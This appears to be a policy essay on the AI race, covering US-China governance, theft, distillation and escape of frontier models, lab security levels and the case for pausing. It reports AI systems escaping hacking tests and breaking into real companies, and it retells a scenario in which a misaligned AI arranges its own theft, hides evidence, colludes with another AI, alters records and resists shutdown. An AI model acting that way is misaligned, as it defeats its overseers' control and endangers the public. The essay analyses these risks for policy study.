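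Chinese statements now express more concern about AI. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay does not commit the government to anything, but it makes it harder to argue that China's leaders have never considered the danger.

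Unofficial talks have gone further than official ones. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, has held 14 rounds of discussions on AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019, and says China and the United States should work together on developing and governing it. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest and pragmatic. Under this approach, each country could improve safety at home without waiting for a grand treaty.

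Kokotajlo has moved in a similar direction and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to do the same. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. A slowdown that China could observe would also be better evidence of restraint than a promise about how the United States would use a finished AGI. But if he is wrong about China, the United States could lose its lead within months.

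## Stolen, copied and escaped systems

A rival can catch up without doing its own research by stealing the leader's system or methods, or by copying the system's behaviour. The leader might also lose control of its own system. The strategy's fifth premise requires the first system to act before any stolen or escaped system becomes dangerous, so the strategy depends heavily on whether the leading project can prevent theft and escape.

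### Five kinds of leak

| Leak | What the recipient gains | How soon | Whether the safeguards survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The finished system | As soon as the thief has hardware to run it | The thief can train them away |
| Theft of methods | The knowledge to train a similar system | Months | Only if the thief also uses the owner's safety methods |
| Distillation | An imitation of the abilities that users can see | Weeks to months | Only those the recipient chooses to copy |
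| Open release | The finished system, for anyone | At once | Users can remove them |
| Escape | Nobody receives it, and the system runs without an overseer | As soon as it has hardware | Its training remains, but outside controls do not |

Stealing a model's weights gives a thief the most for the least work. RAND (2024), an American policy research organization, noted that GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, but estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). To run stolen weights, a thief needs only hardware and the model's architecture (the structure of the network), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time. A thief would gain much more today. According to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026),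 OpenAI announced in August that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework, in one of its models.

A company trains its model to refuse certain requests and adds safeguards outside the model, such as filters and staff who watch for misuse. Someone who steals the model can remove the refusals with more training, and the outside safeguards no longer apply. A model might be able to resist such retraining, but then its makers could not correct their own mistakes by retraining it either.

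Methods are harder to guard than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods exist in code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give one away. About every eight months from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, someone who stole two years' worth of methods would need only an eighth as much computing power. The thief would still have to train a model, which takes time, and would decide how much safety training to give it.

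In an open release, the developer publishes the weights on purpose, which can help defenders. According to *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026), two OpenAI programs escaped a hacking test in July and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face's security team tried to reconstruct the attack, the leading American models refused to help because they had been trained not to assist with break-ins. The team instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. But open release also makes the strategy harder, because thousands of others can then run a follower's model. Even if a careful leader withholds its own weights, a company a few months behind may publish a similar model, and the leader then has only those few months before anyone can run one.

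AI systems have already escaped from tests. Cain reports that Anthropic searched its records of 141,006 tests and found three occasions when Claude had hacked into a real company. Two of the companies did not know until Anthropic told them. The systems were carrying out exercises that their developers had set, and in Cain's account none of them copied its own weights elsewhere. An aligned system would have no reason to do so. Escape therefore threatens the strategy mainly when a project, or a less careful rival, has misjudged its own system.

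### Why a leak is worse than an ordinary rival

Although a longer lead makes ordinary rivals less dangerous, it makes theft more dangerous, because the thief gets whatever the leader has. In the timing condition s + d < g, the gap g is the time until a rival becomes dangerous. If someone steals the weights, g shrinks to the time the thief needs to get them running. In the *lock down the labs* section of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argued that all the money and talent behind the American effort wouldn't matter if China could steal the result.

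A partial leak can also shorten the leader's advantage by years. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese plan to follow closely behind the United States until China can make enough chips of its own. In this plan, smuggled chips and stolen advances would keep the gap to one or two years instead of four or five.

A thief is also likely to be less careful than the system's owner. A rival that builds its own system probably learns something about how such systems go wrong, but a thief can skip that experience. The thief also may not have the owner's safety researchers or know which faults they were still trying to fix.

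Worst of all for this strategy, the risk of theft makes it dangerous to slow down. A careful project is supposed to hold its system back while it checks it, and a thief can strike at any time while it waits. If the chance of theft is the same each month, the chance that the weights are still safe falls like this:

| Chance of theft per month | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
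| 10% | 53% | 28% | 8% |
| 5% | 74% | 54% | 29% |
| 1% | 94% | 89% | 79% |

These rates are invented, and the real rate would probably rise as the system became more valuable. At 10% a month, a project that needed a year for safety work would probably have its weights stolen before it finished. It might then decide to launch with the work incomplete.

### How secure the laboratories are

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and defined five security levels for weights, according to the attackers that each should stop.

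| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff can use the weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of security |
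| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network for weights not in production use, eight independent layers |

The hardware limits at SL4 rely on the size of the weights, which take up terabytes. If the only connection passes one megabyte a second, copying two terabytes takes about 23 days, which gives guards a good chance of noticing. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would be extremely useful, while others thought they would fail and also obstruct legitimate work. Limits on copying speed would do little to protect a method that fits into a few lines of code.

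In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND also listed 38 ways to steal weights, from unpatched software to bribery, and warned that good protection against one does not make up for being vulnerable to another.

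Outsiders cannot tell exactly how secure the laboratories are, because companies do not publish their security levels, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI. The speaker also says that some developers still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) summarizes an investigation by Gladstone AI, which had unusual access to the laboratories. Gladstone found that an attack costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre, and that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to critical secrets, including weights.

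That investigation is more than a year and a half old, but a break-in this July suggests that the problem remains. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) reports that Hacktron, a security startup, got into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts. This is better evidence about the theft of methods than of weights, because getting into employees' accounts falls far short of copying the weights. A foreign intelligence service would have far more people and money than a startup, and could also recruit or blackmail staff.

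Better security is coming slowly. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) aims for protection against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029, and starts with the buildings, hardware and staff that companies have to plan years ahead. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the government should speed this up with a national programme. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI will probably match the best human AI researchers in 2027, even a programme that met the standard's target would finish too late.

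Strong security for methods would also change how a laboratory works. The main principle is compartmentalization, meaning each person knows only the part they need. At the two highest levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel, communication and remote work. These measures would slow research and reduce the laboratory's lead. They could also weaken safety work, because a researcher who sees only one part of a system is less likely to notice that the whole is misaligned, and outside evaluators would find it even harder to get access.

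### Distillation by Chinese companies

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which takes many queries but no break-in. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Their joint advisory (2026) alleges that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that they got around regional restrictions through a grey market of resellers called "transfer stations". The agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

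China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused the United States of trying to suppress competition (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run *Global Times*). In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

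The advisory is good evidence that distillation happened, but weaker evidence that it explains most of China's progress. Some of its details cannot be right. For example, it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out later in 2025.

The advisory also alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to Cain, Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, the government's order suspended access until 1 July, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 fifteen days later. Moonshot had less than three weeks of public access to Fable 5, so either distillation can add a lot of ability very quickly or most of Kimi K3's ability came from somewhere else.

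Z.ai's GLM-5.3 beat the leading American models at finding known software flaws, which a company that only imitated those models should struggle to do. However, the agencies say the companies try to copy the best abilities of each American model, and a model that learns from several others can beat any one of them at something. It seems safer to treat copying as one factor among several in the companies' progress.

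Distillation can copy only what users can see, so a project could prevent it by giving no one else access to its first system. That would suit a secret pivotal act, but defensive deployment depends on giving many people access. The agencies recommend that companies look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers could harm a hospital or power company that was wrongly suspected while trying to repair its software.

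### The case for securing the laboratories first

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and was later head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, thinks companies should fix their security before they go any further. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, interviewed him in November, soon after he had joined OpenAI's board, though he spoke as a private citizen. The argument goes roughly as follows:

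1. If developers do not slow down, there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year.
2. If it arrives through such a rapid takeoff, people will quite likely lose control of their AI systems at some point.
3. Developers will therefore probably need to slow down during the takeoff.
4. With today's security, slowing down would be very costly, because somebody could well steal the system, or the techniques for building it, while its owner held it back.
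5. Companies should therefore pause algorithmic progress now, until they can secure their weights and research secrets.

Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed and take no precautions that would slow them much. If nearly all of that risk comes from superintelligence, the full-speed figures imply that the risk of takeover within the year would be more than 30% if superintelligence arrived. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarizes the view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can, but doesn't give a time period.

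If Christiano is right, a project cannot count on using its lead to work on safety while someone else can steal its systems and catch up, so it has to secure them before the final stage of AGI development.

#### Objections to a pause

One objection is that a pause gives up a lot to solve a problem that companies already want to solve. War on the Rocks reports that people who favour light regulation think companies have strong reasons of their own to avoid accidents and Chinese domination, so the United States should restrict chip exports and innovate faster. But most of the harm from a stolen superintelligence would fall on people outside the company, so the company has less reason than society to prevent it. Innovating faster also doesn't help if the thief gets each innovation.

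A pause now is harder to justify for someone who expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. If Erdil is right, companies that pause now will probably give up years of progress to guard against a theft that would have mattered much less. Another worry, quoted in Patel's headline for the debate, is that after a pause now "people still won't understand what's at stake". A later pause, when the danger was more obvious, might win more support, but it might also come after the theft.

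Rivals might also keep developing AI while American companies paused. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI a very plain idea. Trump said on 20 November, the day after meeting Xi, that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", but China's account of the meeting gave little detail. If American companies paused until they met the SL5 standard in 2028 or 2029, the pause would last more than a year, longer than any recent lead.

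How much ground the American companies would lose by pausing depends on the dispute about distillation. If copying is the core of Chinese development, Chinese progress should slow once the American companies stop producing anything new to copy. If the Chinese ministry is right that distillation is just an ordinary technique, Chinese companies would keep going and could overtake them. American officials who blame distillation for China's progress therefore have more reason than most to think that the American companies could pause without losing much ground.

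Better security could also encourage racing. The forum post *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* points out that winning is worth less if the loser can steal the winner's weights, so securing the weights might lead each side to take more risks to win. The post does not claim that this effect outweighs the benefits of security. For a careful project it probably doesn't, because a project with insecure weights cannot use its lead at all. But the effect is a reason to combine better security with assurances about what the winner will do.

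### A thought experiment about an escaped system

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) explores what might happen if the leading system is misaligned and arranges its own theft. The scenario changes the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* by giving OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind it and having OpenBrain's misaligned system, Agent-4, resist being shut down.

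In the story, Agent-4 helps run OpenBrain's security. It expects its overseers to discover its real aims, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights and hides the evidence. The Chinese company's AI is also misaligned, and the two systems agree to work together without either government knowing.

A leaked memo then makes OpenBrain's suspicions public. The two competitors merge, and the American government has Agent-4 and the merged company's system, Elara-3, assess each other's alignment. Elara-3 is aligned and correctly concludes that Agent-4 is not. But Agent-4 has altered its records and casts doubt on Elara-3, so the experts cannot be sure. The president orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down anyway. The Chinese company also freezes its copies of Agent-4, but by then Agent-4 has sent others elsewhere.

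Agent-4 then makes its weights public and offers its services to dozens of governments. It tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. The United States threatens sanctions, and also offers 15% of its AI computing power, with access to Elara-3, to countries that accept inspections. Many accept, but more than a dozen refuse and start using Agent-4, which gradually gains control of their weapons. Agent-4 also helps criminals, so that governments need its help against crime.

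By December 2027, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally have enough weapons to do enormous damage, but they put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. The United States has far more computing power, and Elara-3 is about to pull far ahead of them. After an Iranian drone attack on an American company's data centre fails to start a wider war, Agent-4 and its ally offer a deal, which Elara-3 and the White House accept. The public part is an arms control treaty that shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for a few months. The secret part divides the universe beyond Earth, with half going to the Chinese system, a quarter to Agent-4, and a quarter to Elara-3 to manage for the United States and its allies. A new AI enforces both parts. People survive and prosper but permanently lose three-quarters of the universe beyond Earth.

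The story is not evidence of how likely these events are. Its main author is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the group, and thinks the deal could just as well have collapsed into a world war. Kokotajlo found the story a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he also thought Agent-4 gave in too easily in the original *AI 2027*.

The scenario does reveal a weakness in treating alignment and security as separate problems. A project that relies on its AI to guard its weights has no defence against a leak if that AI is misaligned. The scenario also shows that a second, safer system may be able to undo little of the damage. Elara-3 has the truth, human support and most of the computing power on its side, yet it still has to bargain. The misaligned systems have two advantages in the scenario: they can break laws without asking anyone, and they can attack wherever attacking is easier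 than defending.

### What a small share of the computing power can do

If an owner can run 100,000 copies of its system, a thief with 7% as much computing power can run 7,000. One of China's largest data centres has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest.

The owner's 14-to-1 advantage in computing power protects it when the outcome depends on the total amount of work. If research progress is proportional to computing power, then in the six months after the theft the thief makes only as much progress as the owner makes in about 13 days, so the owner regains most of a six-month lead. This requires the owner to keep working at full speed. If it stops to work on safety, the gap does not reopen, and a second theft would close it again.

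The owner's fourteen-fold advantage helps much less when the thief needs only one success. If each of the thief's 7,000 copies makes one attempt at a catastrophic attack, with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999⁷⁰⁰⁰, or about 50%. If the owner's advantage made each attempt fourteen times less likely to succeed, that chance would fall to about 5%. But if the thief could repeat the whole round every day, the chance of at least one success would climb back to about 50% within two weeks.

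Identical copies might all try similar attacks and fail for the same reason, which would lower the thief's real chances. But the owner's advantage may also be smaller than it looks. An owner that spends 20% of its computing power on defence has only about three defending copies for each of the thief's. Ten thieves, each with 7% of the owner's computing power, would together have 70% as much as the owner.

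The owner therefore has to catch the thief early, while there are few copies and few recipients, or have defences in place before the theft. A leak is hardest to survive during the months when people are still installing those defences.
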